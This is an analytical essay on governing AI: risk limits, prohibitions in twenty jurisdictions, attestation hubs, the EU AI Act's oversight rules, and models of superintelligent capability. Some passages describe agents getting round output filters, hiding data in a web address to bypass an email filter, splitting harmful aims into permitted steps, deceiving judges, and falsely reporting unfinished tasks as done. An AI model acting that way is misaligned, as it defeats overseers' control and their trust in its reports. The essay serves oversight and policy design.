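The limit rules out the first plan. If the agent ignored risks below the limit, it would close one street at a time, but the penalty leads it to turn off the whole district instead.

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, each with a 0.0005 chance of a violation. Every action is within the limit, but the agent would still average 5 violations a day (10,000 × 0.0005). To average fewer than one a year, it would have to keep the mean chance per action below 1 in 3.65 million.

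A better rule would limit the risk from everything the system does over a period. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe the risk estimate as covering a whole policy, meaning a way of acting over time. But if the agent's limit of 0.001 applied to a full day's work, each action could have only a one in ten million chance of a violation on average. A model trained on court records won't be able to distinguish that from one in a million. Testing is also difficult, because being 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 3.65 million would require about 11 million independent trials without a violation.

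The law doesn't have to demand this much for every kind of harm. Bajgar and Horenovsky point out that in 2018 Americans tolerated about 1.3 deaths for every 10,000 vehicles on the road. They expect advanced AI may be able to do far better in some applications.

### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers unforeseen dangers without requiring anyone to predict how courts will rule. Its drafters knew that chemists would keep inventing poisons, so they didn't rely on a list. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or research, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The convention therefore allows chlorine for water treatment but bans its use in bombs.

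The convention covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin or method of production, much as a ban on AI behaviour would apply to any form of AI. Inspectors use its lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide what to monitor, but the lists don't limit the ban. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The convention still prohibited the attack, and governments added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention the convention only as a model for the institutions that AI would need, but its definition may be at least as useful.

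Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is the closest equivalent in AI law. As adopted in 2024, it bans eight practices, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them. Several bans refer to putting a system into service "for this specific purpose", and none names an architecture. For example, an employer may not use any kind of AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

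Purpose is less useful for defining forbidden behaviours. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers while looking for a faster way to finish a report, nobody intended a break-in. A ban that depended on human intent would miss the kind of conduct that makes autonomous systems worrying. Article 5's ban on manipulation suggests a solution. It covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of seriously distorting someone's behaviour, where significant harm is likely. A rule about effects can apply whether or not any human or machine intended them.

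AI also lacks a good substitute for "types and quantities". The type and quantity of a chemical are evidence of what its owner intends to do with it. A farmer with a tonne of fertiliser probably wants to grow crops, but a tonne of nerve agent has no use in farming. Having a general-purpose model is not similar evidence, because the same weights can help both a nurse and a poisoner. A regulator might learn more from what a company has connected the model to. For example, a system that answers customers' emails has no obvious need for access to an electricity grid.

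### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

Most governments have so far regulated what people do with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, draft working paper, August 2026) covers twenty influential economies that don't host a developer of the most advanced models, including Brazil, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

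Schwab and four colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases and government guidance for rules on general-purpose AI up to 30 July 2026. They worked from the original texts, with some help from AI in extracting and translating them, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, so that readers could tell an absence of rules from an incomplete search. The study excludes the United States, China and all military rules, and the researchers warn against generalising from their sample. Their counts include guidance and unpassed bills as well as laws in force.

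Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions. Ninety forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid a harmful outcome. They chose these three categories because dividing the prohibitions only into uses and behaviours would have put almost all of them in one group. Legislatures almost always regulate the conduct of people and companies rather than that of AI systems.

This emphasis on use leaves developers free to build many kinds of AI, but officials usually have to wait for someone to break the rules. By contrast, a regulator can test for a forbidden capability before release. About half of the prohibitions on use are legally binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect.

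Detection is also weak, since 56% of the prohibitions provide no way to notice a violation and the rest usually rely on the company to monitor itself. Absolute bans do worst, with 27 of the 39 lacking any detection mechanism. They tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints or ordinary policing, while conditional bans more often belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

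The prohibitions rarely deal with the most serious dangers. Schwab and colleagues found only one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking capabilities. Many of the existing bans extend older laws on matters such as child protection, elections and fraud, but there were no equivalent laws to extend to these dangers. Some relevant rules may exist in military law, which the study did not cover.

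Even governments worried about the same danger define it differently. Four of their documents address loss of human control over AI, and a developer could satisfy any one of them while violating the other three. Emirati ethics guidelines forbid systems to hurt or deceive people autonomously, which is a rule about behaviour. The Australian state of New South Wales refers to limits on self-replication and to switches that can stop a system in real time, which are closer to design rules. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. The European Union's code of practice commits developers not to proceed when risks are unacceptable, so it regulates how a company manages its work.

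### The deadline for an international agreement

An international agreement could set common definitions. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach one by the end of 2026, with working rules and robust enforcement. By July 2026 its supporters included over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people, 15 of them winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

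By that standard, much of today's law does not set red lines. Schwab and colleagues class 90% of the European Union's prohibitions as conditional. For instance, under Article 5, police may use live facial recognition in public to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack, subject to safeguards.

The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but it offers examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The categories blur easily in these examples. One example of a limit on AI behaviour is a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. This ban restricts what developers do and depends on what the agent is capable of, so it would apply even if the agent had never misbehaved.

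Governments look very unlikely to meet the deadline. On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before deployment and asked countries to explore a new institution under the United Nations. They represent 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding, leaves the technical thresholds for later negotiation and was not signed by the United States, China, Britain or France.

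Talks on weapons that kill without human control, one of the campaign's own examples, also produced no commitment to binding rules in November. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the talks require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Three days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

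### Vague rules and cautious machines

Critics often object that broad prohibitions use vague terms. Defenders can reply that courts have always given meaning to such terms by deciding cases. Bajgar and Horenovsky base their proposal on that practice. But a machine that predicts court decisions would respond to vagueness differently from a person.

Suppose a journalist asks an AI system to investigate a politician's finances. The request sets the politician's privacy against freedom of speech, and judges might be evenly divided. The model would then estimate a 0.5 chance of a violation, which is 500 times the limit in the example above, so the system would refuse or ask for human advice. A human journalist with a reasonable legal argument would often go ahead. A very low limit would therefore turn vague rights into strict ones and make AI systems avoid almost anything that judges might disagree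 about.

Differences between countries make this worse. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that systems could cope with them by avoiding conduct that any part of the adjudication system might condemn. This would create a universal standard, but the strictest court would set it. Lawmakers could reduce that court's influence by protecting fewer rights or by setting a higher limit for less serious violations. The proposal works best for killing and torture, on which courts mostly agree, and worst for speech and privacy.

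### Harm from permitted acts

Many AI systems can also cause harm together even when none of them violates anyone's rights. If thousands of navigation apps send drivers down the same village street to save each a minute, the village becomes unpleasant to live in, but none of the apps breaks the law by sending them there. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that their proposal offers only limited protection against such structural risks, which both AI systems and courts may fail to foresee.

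Current law doesn't fill this gap. Every incident-reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found requires one company or public body to report on its own system, service or conduct. None of the twenty jurisdictions has a body whose job is to combine the reports and look for harm that isn't visible in any single one.

The same weakness limits how well bans on particular behaviours can control the way AI develops. A system doesn't kill, rob or torture anyone by helping to design a more capable successor. Each generation could respect every right on the list while people gradually lost the ability to understand or correct the next. A convention could forbid particular steps, such as unauthorised self-copying, but lawmakers would then again have to identify dangerous steps in advance.

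### Compliance and design

A company also has to make its system obey the rules. In July 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that had acted without authorisation against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. Developers therefore can't yet guarantee that their systems will obey even the clearest candidate on the council's list, the ban on breaking into computers.

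One way to apply the negative-rights proposal would be to place the prediction model outside the AI system, as a filter that checks each plan just before the system acts and blocks the risky ones. This would leave the form of AI almost entirely open, because any system has to send some signal before it can affect the world. But Bajgar and Horenovsky warn against relying on this filter. A system whose only goal is its task will treat the filter as an obstacle, and may look for the nearest plan that passes while doing much the same damage. More capable systems will be better at finding such plans.

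They would instead train the system to pursue its task and avoid the penalty together, so that respecting rights becomes one of its goals. They also suggest capping the reward for its task, because a large enough reward could outweigh any penalty. Both measures restrict an AI's goals, which are part of its form. The prediction model also has to be able to interpret the system's plans. If nobody could translate those plans into a readable description, the system might have to stay idle, even if it was harmless.

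A system that tries to obtain favourable rulings also has a reason to deceive the judges. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest cancelling some plans at random and letting a future, better-equipped court assess what the system predicted would have happened. Since the system never carried out those plans, it could not have used them to influence the court. They also want courts to be able to revise earlier rulings when new evidence of harm or deception emerges. They say the problem is unsolved and that other approaches to AI safety share it.

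The World Economic Forum council wants red lines to change how developers build AI. It argues that a useful red line should be hard to comply with, and that simple filters on a system's output should not be enough. It would like high-confidence guarantees like those regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. Ideally, the guarantee would be a formal proof, and otherwise a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

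How much a ban on behaviour restricts the design of AI will therefore depend largely on how much evidence regulators demand. If they accept good test results, developers could use many designs. But if they insist on mathematical proof that a system will never break into a computer, a small program that engineers can check line by line might qualify, while today's large language models would not.

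## Can consequential actions be controlled while reasoning is left free?

Requiring proof of how an AI system will behave tends to restrict how developers can build it. Regulators could instead require evidence about a particular act just before it takes effect. Medicine has long worked this way. Nobody supervises each step of a doctor's reasoning, but a doctor who decides that a patient needs morphine can't prescribe it without a verified patient record, a check for dangerous drug interactions and a valid registration to prescribe, each from a different source.

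Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes the same arrangement for AI agents. It covers consequential actions, meaning those whose effects are serious or irreversible, such as prescribing a drug or moving a large sum of money. An agent may plan and reason freely about these actions, but it cannot carry them out itself.

### From intent to permission

The agent acts as a courier. It collects evidence and takes it to a program called the hub, which controls the action:

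1. The agent declares what it intends to do. The hub replies with a random identifier for that one request and a list of the evidence it needs.
2. The agent contacts an independent source for each fact on the list. The source checks the fact and returns an attestation, a signed statement that the condition holds. The statement includes the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The agent submits the attestations. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, the identifiers match, and nothing is missing or out of date. It then applies a fixed policy, which always gives the same answer for the same facts, and refuses unless every condition holds.
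4. If the answer is yes, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a permit for that action alone. It records the decision in a log where each entry depends mathematically on earlier ones, so anyone who altered an old entry would invalidate those that follow.

The agent can't forge an attestation, because it doesn't have the sources' signing keys. It also can't reuse an old one, because the identifier would be wrong. An outsider can later check the signatures and rerun the policy to see whether the hub decided correctly.

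Salfeld-Nebgen argues that software that only monitors an agent would miss the most important facts. It can detect which tool the agent is using and with what settings, but a prescription for a familiar drug at a plausible dose looks the same whether the prescriber's registration is valid or lapsed last week.

### A prescription for a transferred patient

Salfeld-Nebgen's main medical example is an agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug in the United States, where the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers prescribers. Suppose the patient is 54 and has just moved from another hospital. The policy would require five facts:

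| Condition | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous interaction with other drugs | Drug-interaction service | Yes |
| Valid DEA registration | Licence service | Yes |
| Registration covers this class of controlled drug | Licence service | Yes |
| Patient is at least 18 | Health record | Yes |
| Release of the patient's earlier medical records has gone through the hub | Receipt from the hub | No |

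The hub rejects the prescription. The agent must first request the release of the records, which is a separate action with its own evidence. The hub then issues a signed receipt, and the agent can try the prescription again.

The policy's five conditions don't cover the dose or whether the patient needs the drug at all, so an agent could prescribe a strong opioid for a mild headache and still pass. For calculations such as the dose, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests having the agent run an approved program and submit a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly. Medical need is harder to check because it is a matter of judgement and no registry can confirm it. The hub would also enforce the policy's mistakes, such as refusing the drug to everyone under 18, even a child in severe pain after an operation.

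It is also unclear whose registration should count. Society can leave a doctor's reasoning alone partly because medical schools and examiners have already tested it, and registration is evidence of that. If the agent uses a human doctor's registration, that doctor presumably has to answer for prescriptions the agent wrote. If the agent needs its own, a regulator has to decide what qualifies an AI system to prescribe, and the answer could easily depend on how the system works. The medical precedent therefore gives less support to checking acts alone than to checking both the acts and the actor.

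So far the model is a proof of concept. Its code has been public since May 2026, but Salfeld-Nebgen reports no field trial, so there is no evidence yet of how often it would stop a bad prescription or delay an urgent one.

### Why not inspect the program instead?

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that no general method can let an inspector examine an agent's program once and establish that it will never do anything forbidden. The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a certain behavioral property and others lack it, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program has it.

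Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the rule "this program never emails the patient list to a stranger". For any calculation that sends no emails, we could write a program that runs the calculation and, once it finishes, emails the list to a stranger. This program breaks the rule if and only if the calculation finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given calculation will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every calculation, so the perfect checker can't exist.

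McCann's alternative is to control programs' effects instead of predicting what programs will do. A program can compute anything, but to send an email or change a database, it must submit a structured request to a fixed boundary. The boundary checks whether the request has the required permission, then performs the action or denies it. Whether a request has permission is easy to decide because it concerns a short piece of data rather than everything the program might do. Operating systems already handle requests from ordinary programs in much the same way.

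Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reach a similar conclusion from the law on cybersecurity. They argue that telling a language model not to delete files is no safeguard, because the model may not follow the instruction. If an agent's job is to summarise emails, its software should let it read the inbox but not send or delete anything.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

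Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that correctly judges the behaviour of every program, but engineers can still verify particular programs. For example, a program that has no command for sending anything will never email the patient list. Developers can also write in a restricted language whose programs can all be checked, although, as McCann acknowledges, those programs can do less. A regulator could use an imperfect checker safely by rejecting every program it can't confirm, but that would exclude many harmless systems and favour designs that are easy to verify.

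The theorem also doesn't show how often a system will misbehave, so it doesn't make testing pointless. It doesn't prove that checking actions one at a time is impossible, either. McCann separately argues that filters on a model's output fail because nobody can define "harmful" or "private" exactly enough in ordinary language. The paper's subtitle, *Why Behavioral AI Governance Fails Structurally*, is stronger than these arguments support, and McCann accepts that several imperfect safeguards together can be safe enough for many uses.

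A simple calculation provides a better argument for the boundary. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most of those actions might be harmless, but an agent looking for a gap has many chances to find one.

The boundary guarantees only that every effect is checked. McCann stresses that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. In a companion paper, McCann reports 454 computer-checked theorems about such boundaries, but none of them can be used to determine which prescriptions a hospital should allow.

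The boundary also constrains design somewhat. Most existing agent software mixes computing with acting, and McCann says developers would have to rebuild it. A law that required this separation inside every agent would regulate the design of the software around the model, though not the model's reasoning. Lawmakers could avoid even that by placing the check in an outside institution. For example, a pharmacy could require the right attestations before dispensing a drug, without needing to know what kind of system wrote the prescription.

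### Which acts need evidence?

Someone has to decide which actions are consequential, and Salfeld-Nebgen leaves this to the organisation that uses the agent. The organisation's list of such actions can easily have gaps. McCann describes an agent that can send emails, search a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks only the emails. The agent finds sensitive data, hides it in a web address and opens that address in its browser, which sends the data out unfiltered.

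One answer is to route every action through the boundary but ask for outside evidence only when the stakes are high. Checking permissions takes very little time. In McCann's test of 50 runs, a typical action took 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. Collecting attestations from several institutions takes longer, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that it may be too burdensome for routine work.

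Officials have some practice at classifying things by risk, since the law already divides drugs into controlled and uncontrolled ones. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends classifying an agent's actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

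McCann's boundary covers what a system does but not what it says, so it wouldn't prevent harm from an agent's advice on weapons. Lawmakers could treat every answer as a consequential action, but no institution could attest in advance that an answer was safe for an unknown reader.

### Wrong and outdated evidence

The hub can verify who signed an attestation but not whether it is true. In the prescribing example, the drug-interaction service also reports whether the drug is controlled. If it wrongly reports that the drug is not controlled, the hub skips the check on whether the prescriber's registration covers that class of drug, even though that check belongs to a different source.

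Salfeld-Nebgen replies that trust should be spread across independent sources, so that no single party supplies the whole basis for a decision. However, each source in the example checks a different fact, so adding sources adds conditions without checking any fact twice. If three sources each independently give a false clearance once in 100 requests, about 3% of requests will contain at least one. To reduce errors, the policy would have to require two sources to check the same fact. If each wrongly clears one dangerous case in 100, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly clear the same case only once in 10,000.

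That calculation also assumes the two sources are independent. If both read the same hospital record, one typing error will mislead them both. An agent that can edit the record could deliberately mislead both sources, and their signatures would still be genuine. Agents therefore shouldn't be able to change the records that others use to check them.

Facts can also change after a source has confirmed them. A doctor may lose a licence ten minutes after the licence service confirmed it. Expiry times limit this risk, and for facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests a very short expiry or another check immediately before the action. Some gap between check and action will always remain, but this is much safer than checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and relying on the result from then on, a practice ASD warns about. In one of ASD's scenarios, an attacker takes over a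 scheduling tool attached to a customer-service agent. Because the agent still relies on old permissions, the attacker can reach customers' accounts and then the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### Harmful plans made of permitted steps

The hardest problem is that an agent can split a harmful aim into steps that are each allowed. Suppose a drug dealer gains control of a clinic's agent and has it write 40 prescriptions for 30 tablets each, in the names of real adult patients with clean records. Every prescription meets the policy, and the dealer's associates collect 1,200 tablets. Salfeld-Nebgen says that the model does not prevent this.

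Salfeld-Nebgen replies that human institutions have the same weakness, since a doctor can also write a formally correct prescription for a corrupt purpose. That is true, but a doctor can write only so many prescriptions a day and risks prison, while an agent could write thousands. The more useful reply is that attestations can be combined with human review of unusual patterns.

Policies could also cover totals. The hub already keeps a record of every decision, so it could count the tablets a clinic has prescribed this week before allowing more. Similarly, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime. But a rule about totals works only where someone can see all the steps. If an agent buys chemicals from one company, rents a laboratory from another and hires a courier from a third, each company's log will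 look innocent.

The same problem affects attempts to control how AI develops. A government could classify starting a large training run as a consequential action that requires attestations from a chip registry and an independent tester. An agent could still help build a dangerous successor through ordinary tasks such as writing code and suggesting experiments. But if every route to the successor needs a large training run, inspectors can concentrate on that step and ignore the thousands that lead up to it. This works less well if developers find ways to improve AI without large training runs. A far more intelligent agent might also find routes that no inspector has thought of.

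### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The most important binding rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* mostly governs design, requiring developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and safely stop the system with a stop button or something similar. *Recital 73*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that the systems themselves cannot override.

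Paragraph 5 is different because it governs an act. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by matching a face on camera, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement is close to institutional attestation and would work the same way whatever kind of AI found the match. Governments can exempt the police and border authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate, although mistakes by these authorities can deprive people of their freedom.

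Nannini and colleagues find that an agent's effects, rather than its architecture, determine which European laws apply to it. The AI Act doesn't define "agent". But once the Act applies, many of its duties concern design. They say developers of high-risk agents should document what type of reasoning the system uses and whether it keeps learning after release. They also conclude that companies cannot lawfully sell a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A system that learned freely from experience might therefore be barred from sale, even if it had never harmed anyone.

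Outside biometric identification, the article doesn't always require approval before an action. Nannini and colleagues interpret it to mean that the need for approval depends on the developer's assessment of the risks. Reviewing actions afterwards may be enough for a draft report, but it won't be enough for a bank transfer or a change to a live database if the harm could be irreversible and the remaining risk is unacceptable.

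*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises *Article 14* for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse what it does. Neither is easy when a system takes hundreds of steps a minute. The article also does not take effect until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

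### Guidance on agents in 2026

Several governments have published advice on agents without waiting for new laws. ASD's guidance appeared on 1 May 2026, and CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, lists itself and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the partners. DTA (2026), Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, followed in June with a standard for government bodies. Nannini and colleagues also describe advice that the Spanish data protection authority issued in February. All three combine rules about acts with rules about design:

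| Source | Acts | Design |
|---|---|---|
| ASD and partners | Human approval before high-impact actions; a fresh permission check for each request | Limits on how agents plan; monitoring of their internal reasoning; proof that their code is unmodified |
| DTA | Approvals for the use of high-impact tools | A set order of tasks; a narrow role for each agent; kill switches |
| Spanish data protection authority | Human oversight if an agent handles untrusted input, has sensitive data and acts on people by itself | Separate memory for different users and purposes, with limits on how long it lasts |

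The Spanish rule on oversight leaves the most room for different forms of AI. It restricts an agent's action surface, the actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and access. For instance, an agent that reads emails from strangers and can see medical files may still draft replies, but a person has to approve them. The rule doesn't restrict how the agent produces the drafts.

The two Australian documents go further into how agents work. People can monitor an agent's internal reasoning only if they or their tools can interpret it, and an agent that rewrites itself would struggle to prove that its code is unmodified. DTA's priorities are also the reverse of Salfeld-Nebgen's. Government bodies "must" define the order of tasks and narrow each agent's role, but they only "should" maintain approvals for high-impact tools. These choices make sense for today's language-model agents,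 which make frequent mistakes on long tasks, but would suit a very different kind of AI less well.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI focuses on human oversight. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as guidance for organisations. The framework, from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, calls for human approval at important checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

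Human approval is weaker than independent evidence in one important way, because the person approving an action may know only what the agent has told them. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which deployed agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A manager relying on such a report could approve a payment for work that nobody had done. Confirmation from the supplier's own system would be more useful than approval from a second manager who had read the same report.

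Approval can also become a formality. At one minute each, 500 requests would take a person more than eight hours. Nannini and colleagues suggest pausing only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval, so that the rest of the work continues and companies have less reason to weaken oversight. They also cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the person in charge may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic way to prevent. IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Auditors could test this by inserting requests that should be rejected and counting how many the approver stops.

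## Would limits on action hold against a far more intelligent system?

A check on consequential actions works only if the agent can't get around it. People design and operate these checks, so a system that plans, programs and persuades far better than people do might find a way past them. If it could, limits on action would fail against the most worrying systems, and governments would probably have to stop anyone from building them.

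Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that restricting what AI systems can do and know matters more than restricting how intelligent they are. Luuk works for the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, and the argument depends heavily on how long it takes to test new ideas in the physical world.

### Intelligence, knowledge and control

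Luuk divides an AI system's competence, meaning its ability to bring about effects in the world, into three pathways:

Competence = IKC + KC + C

Intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) each range from 0 to 1. Intelligence is the ability to pick out ideas that will pass a test, compared between systems with the same knowledge and computing budget. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running experiments or gaining new permissions. Control is the range of actions it can take.

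The IKC pathway uses all three, for example when a system invents a new pathogen and has a laboratory make it. The KC pathway needs no invention, because the system follows an existing recipe. The C pathway needs no invention and hardly any understanding. Luuk's examples of this pathway are political leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm with it.

According to this formula, a system with no control has no competence, however intelligent it is. We can rewrite the formula as C × (1 + K + IK). With full knowledge (K = 1), raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases competence by half, from 2C to 3C, whereas doubling control always doubles competence. The formula therefore gives control priority without relying on any evidence. Luuk presents it as an accounting device, not a measured law. The formula also takes a system's control as given, although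 the main worry about a very intelligent system is that it would obtain more.

The case for restricting a system's knowledge uses Archimedes as an example. He was arguably as brilliant as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the results of experiments that nobody would run for another two thousand years. Luuk thinks a superintelligent system would face the same constraint. That seems right for discoveries that need new evidence. But a system trained on much of what people have written has far more information to work with than Archimedes did, and it might discover a lot by combining results that no single person has read together.

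### Six conditions for a rapid catastrophe

Luuk lists six conditions that would together be enough for a superintelligent system to cause a catastrophe quickly, meaning within minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. Someone creates a superintelligent system.
2. The system already has the knowledge it needs, or it lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something decisive, such as critical infrastructure.
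5. That knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses this ability.

Luuk assumes the sixth condition for the sake of argument and focuses on the third and fourth. If a catastrophe would require new physical technology, the system would have to run experiments, and thinking harder doesn't make cells grow faster. A promising drug molecule takes days or weeks to synthesise, weeks or months to test for toxicity and years to put through clinical trials. The third condition would therefore usually fail. Institutions can make the fourth fail by placing chokepoints between knowing how to do something and being able to do it.

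Some catastrophes would need no new technology. A dangerous device may already exist, protected by a single password, or a system may be able to do all the damage through software. In those cases, whether limits hold depends almost entirely on the fourth condition.

The six conditions also cover only rapid catastrophes, and Luuk acknowledges that slower or accidental ones could happen without those conditions. The owners of a power grid might give a system control over five years as they come to rely on it, even if the system couldn't seize control in two weeks.

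### The speed advantage

Luuk next asks how much faster a more intelligent system could make discoveries. Suppose two systems choose which ideas to test. The more intelligent one picks the best available idea with probability h and otherwise picks at random. The less intelligent one does the same with probability l. If r is the share of ideas that are productive, a random pick succeeds with probability r, so the first system's overall chance of picking a productive idea is h + (1 − h)r. Its speed advantage, M, is the ratio of the two systems' chances:

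M = (h + (1 − h)r) / (l + (1 − l)r)

If h is 0.9, l is 0.1 and one idea in ten is productive (r = 0.1), the chances of success are 0.91 and 0.19, so the more intelligent system is about 4.8 times as fast (M = 4.8). If half the ideas are productive, M falls to about 1.7, because even random choices often succeed. As r nears zero, random choices almost never succeed, and M approaches h/l, which is 9 here.

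Luuk emphasises that this ceiling stays the same however difficult the problem is, but the ceiling follows from Luuk's definition of intelligence. Because h is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so no system can be more than 1/l times as fast as another. How reassuring that is depends on l, and nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. In Luuk's widest comparison, l is 0.0009, which gives a ceiling of about 1,000. A project that takes people ten years would take 13 months at 9 times the speed, but less than four days at 1,000 times.

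The formula also assumes that every test takes the same time for both systems. A system that invented a faster test or ran thousands of tests at once could have a larger advantage. Luuk replies that someone would have to validate the new test too, and that running many experiments in parallel doesn't help when each depends on the last. Both points are reasonable, but Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that the model leaves this out.

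### Six simulated scenarios

Luuk tested these ideas in a simulation. Each agent searches among 100 possible discoveries, some of which it can test only after confirming others. In five of the six scenarios, the search also includes dead ends, up to nine for every real possibility. A physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. Two scenarios add chokepoints at ten discoveries that many others depend on. Testing these requires authorisation, which makes a digital test take 20 times as long and a physical test 5 times as long.

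Luuk ran agents at five levels of intelligence 100 times each in every scenario, for 3,000 runs in total. The table compares an ordinary agent (0.1) with a superintelligent one (0.9). It shows the average time each agent took to make every discovery it could, and the gap is the difference between the two agents' times.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
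| Most knowledge already available, no added dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, many dead ends | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 84.7 |
| Digital, no chokepoints | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 | 79.8 |
| Digital, with chokepoints | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 | 94.5 |
| Physical, no chokepoints | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 | 7,774 |
| Physical, with chokepoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 | 8,247 |

Luuk uses the top two rows to pose a dilemma for people who expect a very rapid catastrophe. Adding dead ends raises the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times, but only because the ordinary agent wastes more time. The superintelligent agent also becomes slightly slower. A large advantage therefore requires a difficult search, and in the physical world a difficult search usually involves slow tests. Even an agent that always picks the best available idea needs 902 units of time in the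 physical domain without chokepoints, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

Luuk also concludes that chokepoints "disproportionately" slow superintelligent agents. In the digital domain they reduce the advantage from 8.6 to 2.8 times.

### Ratios and gaps

The ratio can shrink without the ordinary agent catching up. Suppose the ordinary agent needs 90 days for a task and a faster agent needs 10, and a new approval procedure adds 40 days to both. They now need 130 and 50 days. The ratio has fallen from 9 to 2.6, but the faster agent still finishes 80 days earlier.

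Similarly, chokepoints in the simulation increased the superintelligent agent's lead over the ordinary one, from 79.8 to 94.5 units of time in the digital domain and from 7,774 to 8,247 in the physical one. The digital chokepoints delayed the superintelligent agent by 41 units and the ordinary agent by about 56. They slowed the superintelligent agent more than the ordinary one only relative to each agent's original speed.

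Chokepoints can still be useful. With them, the superintelligent agent took nearly five times as long to finish in the digital domain, which would give people more time to notice a problem and respond. But both agents had to wait in this comparison. If only the superintelligent agent had to wait, the ordinary agent would still finish in 90.3, and the gap would fall from 79.8 to 38.8. Approval rules should therefore slow the AI without slowing the people who defend against it. For example, requiring three signatures before anyone can disconnect a hacked server would slow a hospital's response to an attack.

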